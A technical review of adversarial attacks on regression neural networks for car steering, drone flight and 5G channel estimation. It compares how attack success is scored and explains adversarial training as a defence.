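# Adversarial training and defensive distillation as defences for regression networks

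## What is a regression network, and when has an attack on it succeeded?

A regression network is a neural network that outputs one or more continuous numbers, such as an angle or a signal strength, whereas a classification network chooses a label from a fixed list. Both are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make the network's output badly wrong. Most research on adversarial examples has dealt with image classifiers, and two well-known defences come from that work. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples paired with correct targets. Defensive distillation means training a second network on the outputs of a first, to make the second less sensitive to small changes in its input. From 2020 onwards, several research groups adapted both defences to regression networks that steer cars, fly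 drones and estimate radio channels. Their results need careful interpretation because the field has not settled what counts as a successful attack on a regression network.

### Three networks that output numbers

The simplest case is steering. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, trained three networks to take one frame from a car's front camera and output one number, the steering angle. They used 33,805 frames of road footage for training and 5,614 for testing, and rescaled the angle to run from -1 to 1. The footage came from Udacity, an online-education company that ran a self-driving competition. Two of the networks, Epoch and Nvidia's DAVE-2, are driving models. The third, VGG16, is an image classifier whose last layer they replaced with layers that output a number.

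DroNet, a small network that flies a drone through city streets, has two outputs. The first is again a steering value from -1 to 1, which sets a turn of up to 90 degrees to either side. The second is a collision probability. In *DroNet*, Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) trained this output as a yes-or-no classifier, on frames from a camera on a bicycle's handlebars that they labelled 0 (far from an obstacle) or 1 (very close). But in flight the drone uses it as a continuous number *p*. The target speed is (1 − *p*) times the maximum, so a *p* of 0.25 sets it to three quarters of the maximum. An attacker can stop the drone by pushing *p* up to 1, or keep it at full speed in front of a wall by pushing *p* down to 0.

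In radio channel estimation, a receiver works out how the channel changed a signal so that it can undo the change. The signal arrives along several paths, each of which weakens and delays it. The transmitter includes known symbols, called pilots, and the receiver compares the pilots that arrive with those it expected, then uses the differences to estimate the rest of the channel. In *Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation*, Catak, Kuzlu and colleagues (2022) trained a network for this task on simulated 5G signals. The network outputs 8,568 numbers at once, one for each combination of 612 frequencies and 14 time slots.

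### Error, gradient and budget

Training a network requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Regression networks usually use the squared error, (*y* − *ŷ*)², where *y* is the true value and *ŷ* the prediction. Its average over a dataset is the mean squared error (MSE). Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 0.5 adds as much as twenty-five errors of 0.1. The square root of the MSE (RMSE) is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the output. The three steering networks of Deng and colleagues had RMSEs between 0.091 and 0.106. A model that always predicts 0, straight ahead, has an RMSE of 0.207 on the same test frames, which is fairly low because most driving is nearly straight.

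The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers increases slightly. In training, those numbers are the network's weights, which are adjusted to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input so that the loss rises.

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far the attacker may move the input. A perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ measures its size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which has 49,152 values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 2.2. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*,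 fooled a steering classifier every time with an L2 perturbation of 0.82 on images of this size. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size would change each value by about one brightness step out of 255.

An attack's perturbation budget has to be judged against the scale of the input. Deng and colleagues set ε to 0.01 for their gradient-sign attack, on pixels from 0 to 1, but allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 in their generator-based attack. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, allowed 0.1 on normalised table columns. Catak and colleagues went up to 3.0 on radio data. The sample rows they print lie within about 0.9 of zero, so if the network's inputs have that scale, their largest budget exceeds the signal.

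*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into two kinds. Fixed-budget attacks do as much damage as they can within a budget ε, while minimum-norm attacks have no budget and search for the smallest perturbation that makes the attack succeed.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only feed in inputs and read the outputs. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box setting for partial access. A black-box attacker can still train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and the attacks Deng and colleagues call "black-box" are of this kind. Excluding the gradient-sign attack, their white-box attacks succeeded about 98%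 of the time on average, and their transfer attacks about 4%. Transfer can work better than this in regression. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) attacked models that estimate drowsiness and reaction time from brain signals, and found that adversarial examples transferred between a linear model and a small neural network.

The assumption of white-box access is based on concrete scenarios, even if it seems to give the attacker a lot. Chernikova and colleagues, for example, suppose that an attacker has taken over one of a car's control units and sends altered camera images over the car's internal network, which does not check who sent them.

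### No boundary to cross

A classifier divides its input space into regions, one per label, and an attack succeeds when it moves an input from one region to another. The classifier's own boundaries therefore determine what counts as success. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that a large change in the underlying scores may leave the label unchanged, whereas in regression the attacker's goal is to change the output itself.

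Chernikova and colleagues treated the same steering task as both classification and regression. For classification, they scaled the steering angle so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, cut it at 0.15 on either side of zero, and called the three parts left, straight and right. A shift from 0.14 to 0.16 then changes the label, while a shift from 0.16 to 0.90 does not, though only the larger shift would put a car off the road. Their example of a regression attack moves the predicted angle from -4.25 to -2.25 degrees, or from -0.17 to -0.09 on the scale. Under the classification rule, this would count as a success because it changes "left" to "straight". Whether a two-degree steering error matters depends on the speed, the road and how long the error lasts.

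Nguyen and Raff add that a good regression network has to respond to its input. If the true function slopes, the output should change with the input, so zero change is the wrong ideal. They note that the methods that prove a classifier robust are based on that ideal, and they saw no obvious way to adapt them to regression. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no natural margins and no formal definition of an attack. The usual solution is to require the output to deviate by at least θ, a threshold that someone has to choose. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) states this requirement in general form.

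### Three ways to score an attack

Deng and colleagues count an attack as successful if it moves the steering prediction by more than Δ = 0.3 from the prediction on the clean image. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that do so. The paper gives two reasons for choosing 0.3. When the car's path was drawn over a road image for deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the car clearly turned the wrong way at 0.3. A plot of success rate against the threshold also showed that all five attacks begin to weaken at 0.3. The second reason seems a weak guide to harm because it concerns the attacks and not the road. Several of those attacks are also designed to shift the prediction by exactly Δ, so some weakening just past that value is to be expected.

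 Put plainly, only the drawn paths are evidence about harm.

The threshold is also demanding, at about three times the networks' ordinary RMSE. An attack that shifts the steering by 0.25 counts as a failure. In one published example, the optimisation attack, which searches for a small perturbation with a chosen effect, moves the prediction for a road image from -0.0423 to 0.2665. That deviation of 0.3088 exceeds the threshold by less than 0.01.

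In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022), Tian and colleagues attacked DroNet and let the success threshold τ vary. Marcello (2025), in lecture slides of the same title, gives their condition as ‖*F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*)‖₂ ≥ τ, where *F* returns both steering and collision probability. A shift of 0.15 in one output and 0.20 in the other reaches τ = 0.25, as does a shift of 0.25 in either alone, although the drone would behave differently in each case. Without a defence, the attack's success rate falls from 100% at τ = 0.1 to 98.45% at 0.5 and 89.15% at 1.0.

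Tian and colleagues made new adversarial examples for each τ, so those figures don't show how one set of attacks fares as the threshold rises. The average perturbation also grew, from about 6% to 25% of the size of the image. The examples for τ = 0.25 changed the output by 0.275 on average, and 99.93% of them reached 0.25, so no more than about a tenth can have reached 0.5. Marcello reports a success rate of 98.45% for attacks aimed at 0.5.

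Catak and colleagues use the name "attack success ratio" for something else. Their text describes it as the share of test samples that an attacker can get wrong. Their formula is the rise in MSE divided by the MSE under attack, averaged over the samples:

(MSE under attack − clean MSE) / MSE under attack

In one of their experiments, a multi-step gradient-sign attack with ε = 1.0 raises the MSE of the undefended network from 0.0281 to 0.0730. The rise divided by the final error is 0.0449 / 0.0730, or about 0.615. They report 0.614, and the difference presumably comes from averaging sample by sample. So a "success" of 0.61 means that the squared error grew to 2.6 times its original value, not that the attack worked on 61% of the signals. Doubling the error gives 0.5, a tenfold increase gives 0.9, and no attack can reach 1.

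This measure makes a network look more robust if it was already inaccurate before the attack. Suppose an attack adds 0.02 to the MSE of two networks. If the first had a clean MSE of 0.01 and the second had 0.04, their ratios are 0.67 and 0.33, so the less accurate network looks twice as robust.

Other authors don't use a success rate. Nguyen and Raff report the MSE under attack, which rose from 14.7 to 48.9 for an undefended network on Boston house prices. That takes the RMSE from roughly $3,800 to $7,000, and readers can decide whether the increase is harmful.

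### One set of attacks, several success rates

In a hypothetical example, attacks on five images move the steering predictions by 0.05, 0.15, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.60. For the last row of the table, we also assume that each clean prediction was off by 0.1 and that each attack pushed it further from the true value.

| Rule | Attacks that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation above 0.1 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
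| Deviation above 0.25 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Deviation above 0.3, as in Deng and colleagues | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Deviation above 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Relative rise in MSE, as in Catak and colleagues | no count | 0.85 |

The choice of success rule affects how defences are judged as much as attacks. Suppose a defence reduces each deviation by 0.06. At a threshold of 0.3, the attack's success rate halves from 40% to 20%, because the fourth image's deviation drops from 0.35 to 0.29. At a threshold of 0.5, the success rate does not change, even though the defence has reduced the deviations by the same amount.

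Besides the threshold, papers differ in which direction of change they count and what they measure the deviation from. Meng and colleagues count only a rise of at least 0.2, the direction the attacker wants, which makes sense when the danger is mistaking a drowsy driver for an alert one. As a control, they tested random noise about as large as their largest perturbations, and it had a 0% success rate. Deng and Tian measure deviation from the clean prediction, while Catak measures it from the true value. The choice matters because an attack can move a wrong clean prediction a long way and bring it closer to the true value. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) makes this point about the DroNet attacks, which did not control where the output ended up and might even have improved it.

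For these reasons, a 40% success rate in one paper and a 60% success rate in another can be ranked only if both papers use the same threshold, output scale, reference point, budget and attack. Classifier research has a milder version of this problem. Cinà and colleagues found that success rates there depend heavily on ε and that researchers use incompatible criteria. Results also depend on the software. One standard attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, on a measure of how close it came to the best known result.

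They recommend reporting robustness as a curve across attack budgets rather than at a single budget, as does the later *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). A regression network also needs a second axis for how large a deviation counts as harm. Zhang and colleagues partly provide this by using four thresholds for each output, so they report their headline figure with its threshold, as 96.3% of images with a steering error above 3.5 degrees.

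## How are adversarial inputs made for a network that outputs a number?

An attacker who wants to distort a network's output has to decide how far to change each input value and in which direction. For a linear model, simple algebra gives the best choice. Most attacks on neural networks extend that calculation and differ mainly in their objective and how they limit the perturbation.

### The linear case

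Suppose a steering model computes f(x) = w·x + b. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant. A perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the products then push the output the same way, and the total shift is

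ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 49,152 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.49. This exceeds the threshold of 0.3 that Deng and colleagues use, although no value has moved by more than 1% of its range. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude and each value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is about 0.002.

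If the limit is on the L2 norm, the best perturbation instead changes each value in proportion to its weight. The smallest perturbation that shifts the output by Δ has an L2 norm of Δ/‖w‖₂. If every weight has magnitude 0.001, a shift of 0.3 requires an L2 norm of about 1.35.

Near any given input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of its output. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* uses this approximation to prove that, if no input value may change by more than ε (an L∞ limit), the best attack on a linearised loss moves every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

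### Gradient-sign attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes exactly that step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

For the squared error, the gradient of the loss is 2(f(x) − y) times the gradient of the output. If the network has one output, f(x) − y is a single number, so it can only flip the direction of the FGSM step. Each image therefore has two possible perturbations, one that raises the output and one that lowers it, and FGSM uses whichever moves the prediction further from y.

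An attacker who doesn't know the true value y might use the network's own prediction instead. For a regression network, unlike a classifier, this makes f(x) − y zero, so the gradient of the squared error vanishes. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* avoids this by computing the gradient at a random point close to x. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) attacked a version of Nvidia's steering network while it drove a simulated car, so they had no correct angle to compare with. They used the output itself as the loss instead of the squared error, raising it to steer right and lowering it to steer left.

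Their measurements fit the linear explanation well. With ε = 1, apparently one brightness step out of 255, the attack moved the steering by 0.48 on average, on a scale from -1 to 1. Random noise of the same strength moved it by 0.002. With ε = 8, the attack moved it by 2.45, pushing the output far outside its normal range, while noise moved it by 0.028. The car left the road within seconds, and a laptop processor could compute the attack at 20 to 30 frames per second.

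A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, which becomes less accurate as the input moves away. The iterated attacks take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

- The basic iterative method (BIM) clips the result after every step so that no value ends up more than ε from where it began.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within the budget.
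- The momentum iterative method (MIM) carries over part of the earlier gradients, which steadies the direction.
- The iterative targeted method (IT-FGSM), which Deng and colleagues used, steps towards a chosen output instead of away from the true one.

On a linear model, BIM's extra steps would gain nothing over FGSM, since the gradient is the same everywhere. The gap between the two attacks is therefore a rough sign of how curved a network is over the distance ε. Catak and colleagues attacked their undefended channel estimator, whose clean MSE was about 0.028. At ε = 0.1, both attacks raised it to 0.0285. At ε = 1.0, FGSM raised it to 0.053 and BIM to 0.073. At ε = 3.0, FGSM reached 0.234, BIM 0.307, PGD 0.317 and MIM 0.324. At large budgets, then, the three iterated attacks raise the error considerably more than FGSM does and differ little from one another.

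Published descriptions of these attacks sometimes differ. In *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models*, Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues (2022) attacked a network that predicts how a base station should aim its radio beam. Their BIM formula includes clipping. The BIM steps that Catak and colleagues give for the channel estimator omit it, and each step has the full size ε, so ten steps could move a value by 10ε. Their results suggest that the code did clip, because otherwise BIM at ε = 0.1 should have done much more damage than FGSM. For PGD, Kuzlu and colleagues describe a random starting point, whereas Catak and colleagues add random noise to the gradient at each step.

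### Attacking two outputs at once

When a network has several outputs, each has its own gradient. Together, the gradients form the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each input value affects each output. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* shows that finding the perturbation with the largest combined effect is easy under an L2 limit but NP-hard in general under an L∞ limit, meaning no efficient method is known, so practical attacks use approximate methods.

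Tian and colleagues designed one for DroNet, the drone network with a steering output and a collision output. They call it the forward derivative-based nontargeted attack (FNA). Marcello sets out the steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian of the two outputs.
2. Score each pixel by adding the absolute values of its two derivatives.
3. Keep only the highest-scoring fraction γ of the pixels.
4. Raise a kept pixel by θ if its two derivatives have a positive or zero sum, and lower it by θ otherwise.
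5. Clip the image to the valid range.

The attack needs no iterations and takes about 0.1 seconds per image. Marcello reports that the output changes sharply even for small γ, and barely visible perturbations can move the collision probability from 0 to 1.

The stated aim is to change the outputs as much as possible, but step 4 maximises their sum. Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 3 for steering and -2 for collision, and another has 2 and -3. FNA raises the first pixel and lowers the second, so steering and collision each rise by only θ. Raising both pixels would raise steering by 5θ and lower collision by 5θ, a combined change five times as large. FNA is well suited to raising both outputs together, which may stop the drone, but less suited to hiding an obstacle, which requires lowering the collision probability. Results for FNA may therefore understate what a single-step attack could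 do to this network.

### Searching for a small perturbation

Gradient-sign attacks work within a fixed budget, whereas optimisation attacks look for a small perturbation with a chosen effect. The original version, for classifiers, searched for the smallest δ that gives the image a chosen label. Deng and colleagues replaced the label with a number, f(x) + Δ, and minimised

‖δ‖₂ + J(x + δ, f(x) + Δ)

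Here J is the loss between the target and the network's output on the perturbed image, which is clipped to valid pixel values. The attack, called Opt in this report, used up to 100 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser also used to train networks.

The formula has no constant to set the balance between its two terms. If J is the squared error, it is very flat near the target, where an output that misses by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the sum. Shrinking the perturbation there reduces the sum by more than the extra error increases it, so the output at the exact minimum always falls short of f(x) + Δ. Yet Opt exceeded the threshold on more than 90% of images. The code presumably uses a target beyond Δ, stops early or weights the terms differently.

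Chernikova and colleagues had included such a constant, c, in their 2019 attack on steering. They minimised

‖δ‖₂ − c · (F(x + δ) − y)²

which rewards any movement away from the true angle y. A large c favours damage and a small c favours a faint perturbation. They tested 100 images and settled on c = 100. On the median image, the squared error rose to 2.4 times its original value. For a tenth of the images it rose more than twentyfold, and in the worst case 69-fold. The perturbations were tiny, with an L2 norm below 0.57 for 90% of the images.

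The 69-fold increase is in squared error, so the error itself grew about eightfold, from a very low level. The highest squared error they plot under attack is 0.014, which is an error of about 3 degrees. Their result shows that very faint perturbations can make an accurate steering network noticeably less accurate, but not that they can make a car swerve.

### Can the Carlini-Wagner attack be adapted to regression?

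Deng and colleagues left out two well-known attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, arguing that both depend on features of classifiers and so cannot be adapted to regression. But several other groups have used a version of Carlini-Wagner on regression networks. The objective above from Chernikova and colleagues is one example.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) minimise the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a penalty. They use binary search to look for the smallest c at which the attack still succeeds. To keep pixels valid, they write each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1, and optimise v, which can take any value. Only the penalty requires classes, because it compares the network's score for the attacker's chosen label with its highest score for any other label. In the basic version, the penalty falls to zero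 once the chosen label is ahead.

A regression version of the attack needs a new penalty that falls to zero once the output has moved far enough. Meng and colleagues published one in 2019, before Deng and colleagues' paper appeared. Tian and colleagues used a similar one for DroNet in their optimisation-based targeted attack (OTA).

| Version | Term added to the perturbation's size | When the attack has done enough |
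|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | c · max(best other score − chosen label's score, 0) | The chosen label is ahead |
| Meng and colleagues | c · max(g(x) + t − g(x′), 0) | The output has risen by t |
| Tian and colleagues (OTA) | c · max(τ − ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂, 0) | The outputs have moved by τ in any direction |
| Chernikova and colleagues | −c · (F(x′) − y)² | Never; c alone sets the balance |

Deng and colleagues are therefore right about the penalty but wrong about the attack as a whole. Their position is more puzzling because Opt is adapted from L-BFGS, an older classifier attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that Carlini-Wagner differs from L-BFGS only in its loss term. Replacing the label with a number made L-BFGS usable for regression, and the same change works for Carlini-Wagner.

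DeepFool can also be adapted to regression. The original method treats the classifier as linear, computes the shortest step to the nearest boundary between labels, takes that step and repeats. For a network that outputs a number, the boundary can be the set of inputs whose output equals f(x) + Δ, and the linear formula for the L2 norm gives the shortest step to it. Wu and colleagues used a DeepFool-style loop in one of their attacks, treating a steering angle of zero as the boundary between left and right.

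The versions differ in how much control they give the attacker. Meng's attack fixes the direction of the change, while OTA fixes only its size. This explains why Marcello describes OTA as targeted but *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* describes both of Tian's attacks as untargeted.

OTA's search is slow because it tries 10 values of c with 1,000 steps for each. It takes about 7.4 seconds per image, roughly 70 times as long as FNA. Meng and colleagues found a similar trade-off between their Carlini-Wagner version and an iterated sign attack. Both succeeded on nearly all examples, and the Carlini-Wagner version needed smaller perturbations but much more computation. On one neural network that estimated drowsiness, its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.40, compared with 1.34 for the sign attack.

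The choice of penalty also affects how strong the attack is. Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties on classifiers and found that the worst needed perturbations about three times as large as the best. This may help explain why Catak and colleagues' version of the attack raised the channel estimator's MSE by only 5%, from 0.0283 to 0.0298, while FGSM with ε = 0.5 did more damage. They describe Carlini-Wagner as more powerful than the gradient-sign methods, but conclude that the network is more robust against it.

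That conclusion doesn't follow. The objective they print minimises the squared difference between the network's output and a target, with no distance term, constant c or required deviation. They don't state the target. This type of attack only moves the output towards its target, so the error probably rose so little because the target was close to the original output or because the attack was adapted incorrectly.

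### One perturbation for every image

All the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each input, whereas a universal perturbation is computed once and added to every image. Zhang and colleagues define it for regression as a single perturbation, within the budget, that moves the output by more than a threshold δ on most inputs.

A linear model has the same weights for every input, so the best perturbation for one image is the best for all of them. A neural network's gradient varies from image to image, so a universal perturbation, meaning a single one applied to every image, has to exploit whatever the gradients have in common.

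Deng and colleagues built their attack, Opt_uni, from the optimisation attack. They compute a perturbation for one image, then go through the rest of the dataset, adjusting the perturbation as little as possible to make it work on each image. Zhang and colleagues instead add up the losses from all the frames of a driving video and minimise the total. Their attack, UniAda, targets steering and speed together, and keeps adjusting the weights of the two goals so that it makes progress on both. On three driving models, it changed the steering by averages of 29.2, 25.6 and 3.5 degrees.

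Wu and colleagues' universal attack was much weaker than their image-specific one. It moved the steering by 0.11 on average at ε = 1 and by only 0.13 at ε = 8. Their algorithm works through a recorded drive and updates the perturbation only when the steering does not yet point in the desired direction. It does not try to increase the shift after that, which could explain why raising ε had so little effect. Under the 0.3 threshold, an average shift of 0.13 would mostly count as a failed attack, but a small constant bias could still take a car off the road on a bend.

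### Training a network to make the perturbations

AdvGAN uses another neural network to generate the adversarial images. It is based on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Deng and colleagues trained the generator using a loss with two equally weighted parts. One part measures how far the driving model's output on the generated image is from f(x) + Δ, and the other penalises images that the discriminator can recognise as altered.

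Training the generator requires access to the driving model or a substitute. The trained generator then turns each new camera frame into an adversarial image in a single pass, without computing gradients. The universal form, AdvGAN_uni, produces one perturbation for all images. Deng and colleagues show an example in which the perturbations from both forms resemble the lane markings on the road, and infer that the generator has learned which features the steering depends on.

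### Results on three steering networks

Deng and colleagues ran all five attacks on their undefended networks with white-box access. The table gives the share of images on which the steering moved by more than 0.3.

| Network | IT-FGSM | Opt | AdvGAN | Opt_uni | AdvGAN_uni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 59.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| DAVE-2 | 31.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
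| VGG16 | 16.2% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 96.3% |

They attribute the low figures for IT-FGSM to its crude method, which only adds the sign of the gradient, whereas Opt and Opt_uni search with an optimiser. This explanation has some merit, because a sign step changes every pixel by the full ε, including pixels that hardly affect the steering. In their example image, IT-FGSM caused visible distortion but moved the steering angle by only 0.07.

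The attacks worked under very different limits. IT-FGSM had five steps and could change a pixel by at most 0.01, while AdvGAN could change it by 0.3 and Opt had no fixed limit. In the linear approximation, IT-FGSM at ε = 0.01 can pass the threshold only if the mean absolute gradient exceeds about 0.0006, so its success rate depends heavily on the limit chosen. Meng and colleagues gave their iterated sign attack 25 steps and searched for a suitable ε, and it succeeded almost every time, though on brain-signal data. The table is therefore good evidence that all three steering networks are vulnerable, but little evidence that gradient-sign attacks are inherently weak against regression.

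Deng and colleagues also suggest that more complex networks resist attack better, because VGG16 has the most parameters and IT-FGSM succeeded on it least often. The other two networks don't fit this pattern. DAVE-2 has less than a fifth as many parameters as Epoch, yet IT-FGSM succeeded on it about half as often.

### Why did so few attacks transfer?

For the black-box tests, Deng and colleagues made perturbations on one network and applied them to the other two. They left out IT-FGSM and Opt because both need gradients from the driving model for every frame. The other three attacks, each tested on six pairs of networks, gave 18 success rates with a mean of 4.35%. The highest was 30.0%, for Opt_uni perturbations made on VGG16 and used against DAVE-2, and all the others were below 10%.

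These results surprised Deng and colleagues, since adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers. A common explanation for that transfer is that classifiers trained on the same task learn similar boundaries. The researchers suggest that regression networks may instead fit the data with different hyperplanes, so that a perturbation made for one network fails on another. They present this as a hypothesis for future work.

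A simpler explanation is that the attacks only just passed the success threshold on the network they were made for. Take two linear models whose weight vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The smallest perturbation that shifts the first model's output by 0.3 shifts the second's by 0.27. If the threshold is 0.3, the attack counts as a failure on the second model, even though that model is almost as vulnerable as the first. Any attack designed to only just pass the threshold will appear not to transfer unless the two networks are nearly identical.

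The data are consistent with this explanation. In the example image, Opt_uni moved the steering by 0.72, AdvGAN_uni by 0.51 and AdvGAN by 0.41. Their average transfer rates follow the same order, at 8.7%, 3.7% and 0.7%. One image is weak evidence, and Deng and colleagues suggest that Opt_uni transfers better because it distorts the image more. Testing the explanation would require reporting how far the transferred perturbations moved the steering on average, or repeating the attacks with a larger Δ.

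In Meng and colleagues' transfer attacks, the average output still shifted considerably. Their models were simpler and took as input the signal power in two frequency bands at each electrode, which leaves two models less room to differ than tens of thousands of pixels do. Even so, their result is a reason not to assume that the 4% average holds for regression networks in general, and not to rely on keeping a network's details secret as a defence.

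## How does adversarial training work when the output is continuous?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training for image classifiers in 2014, using one gradient step to make each adversarial example. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, using several steps per example. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) write both versions as a single objective and treat the number of steps as the only difference.

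Adversarial training works only partly for classifiers, even after a decade of refinement. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust listed model for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, correctly classifies 75.28% of images under a standard set of attacks. Without an attack, it correctly classifies 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

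### The min-max objective

For a regression network f with weights w, the objective is

min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + δᵢ))² ]

The inner part is an attack. For each training input xᵢ, it looks for the perturbation within the budget that gives the largest squared error. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average of those worst errors.

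This formula differs from the one used for classifiers only in its loss, which is squared error instead of cross-entropy. The difficulties are solving the inner problem and deciding whether yᵢ is still the right answer for a perturbed input.

### An exact answer for linear models

For a linear model, the inner problem has an exact solution. With a budget of ε per input value, the largest possible output shift is again ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the worst case this shift adds to the existing error, so the loss for one input is

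(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)²

Suppose a linear model has weights of (0.5, −0.3), and the input (0.7, 0.1) has a true value of 0.52. The model predicts 0.32, which leaves a residual of 0.2 and a squared-error loss of 0.04. With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first input value and raises the second, giving (0.6, 0.2). The prediction falls by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.08, so the residual grows to 0.28 and the loss rises to 0.0784.

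Expanding the square gives a worst-case loss of the original 0.04, plus 2 × 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.032, plus 0.08² = 0.0064. Both added terms grow with the weights, so adversarial training penalises large weights and may fit the clean data less closely as a result. Weights of (0.42, 0), for example, raise the clean loss to 0.051 but lower the worst-case loss to 0.072.

The same formula holds for budgets set in other norms, but the measure of the weights changes. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for any norm. For instance, an L2 budget penalises the L2 norm of the weights. In the example above, that norm is 0.583, and an L2 budget of 0.1 raises the loss only to 0.067.

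Statisticians have long used such penalties. Lasso adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the squared error and tends to set many weights to exactly zero, while ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared L2 norm and shrinks the weights more evenly. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) compared these methods with adversarial training on records of 442 diabetes patients, predicting disease progression from ten measurements. As they increased the penalty, training against a per-value budget produced nearly the same weights as lasso, including the zeros. Training against an L2 budget resembled ridge regression until ε reached about 0.3, where all the weights dropped to zero.

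Adversarial training with too large a perturbation budget can produce a model that is robust but useless. Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023 that above a certain budget, which can be computed from the data, the best adversarially trained linear model ignores its input. A steering network that always predicts straight ahead would also have an attack success rate of 0%, so a robustness figure means little without the model's error on clean inputs.

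At the other extreme, a small budget may not stop the model from fitting the training data exactly. A linear model with more weights than training examples can usually fit the data exactly in many ways. The 2022 and 2023 papers prove that for every budget below a threshold, adversarial training picks the exact fit with the smallest weights. Lasso and ridge regression reach such a fit only in the limit, as their penalty shrinks to zero. In the two-value example, the threshold is 0.7. Below it, the best weights are (0.743, 0), which predict 0.52 exactly, and above it they are (0, 0).

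### Why neural networks need an approximation

Neural networks have no formula for the worst-case perturbation. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) explains that finding this perturbation is generally intractable for nonlinear functions, because the loss may have many local peaks. The usual solution is to run a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and treat the result as the maximum.

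An attack that misses the worst perturbation underestimates the worst-case loss, so the network trains against a weaker adversary than it may face. The 2025 paper avoids this for kernel regression, which fits a linear model to a transformed version of the input, by letting the adversary perturb the transformed features instead of the input. The worst-case loss then has the same form as in the linear case, (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², where δ is the budget in feature space and ‖f‖ measures how complex the function is. This is an upper bound on the loss that a corresponding set of input perturbations can cause, so reducing it tightens the limit on the damage from those attacks. PGD training of a steering network offers no comparable guarantee.

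### Offline and online training

In practice, the most important choice is when to make the adversarial examples. Offline training makes them once:

1. Train a network on clean data.
2. Attack that network on the training inputs and save the perturbed inputs with their original targets.
3. Train a network on the clean and saved data together.

Online training makes them continually:

1. Take a small batch of training inputs.
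2. Attack the network with its current weights.
3. Update the weights using the perturbed batch, perhaps mixed with clean data.
4. Discard the perturbed inputs and repeat with the next batch.

Only the online version approximates the min-max objective, because the inner maximum changes whenever the weights do. It also takes much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack, the common choice for CIFAR-10, makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation.

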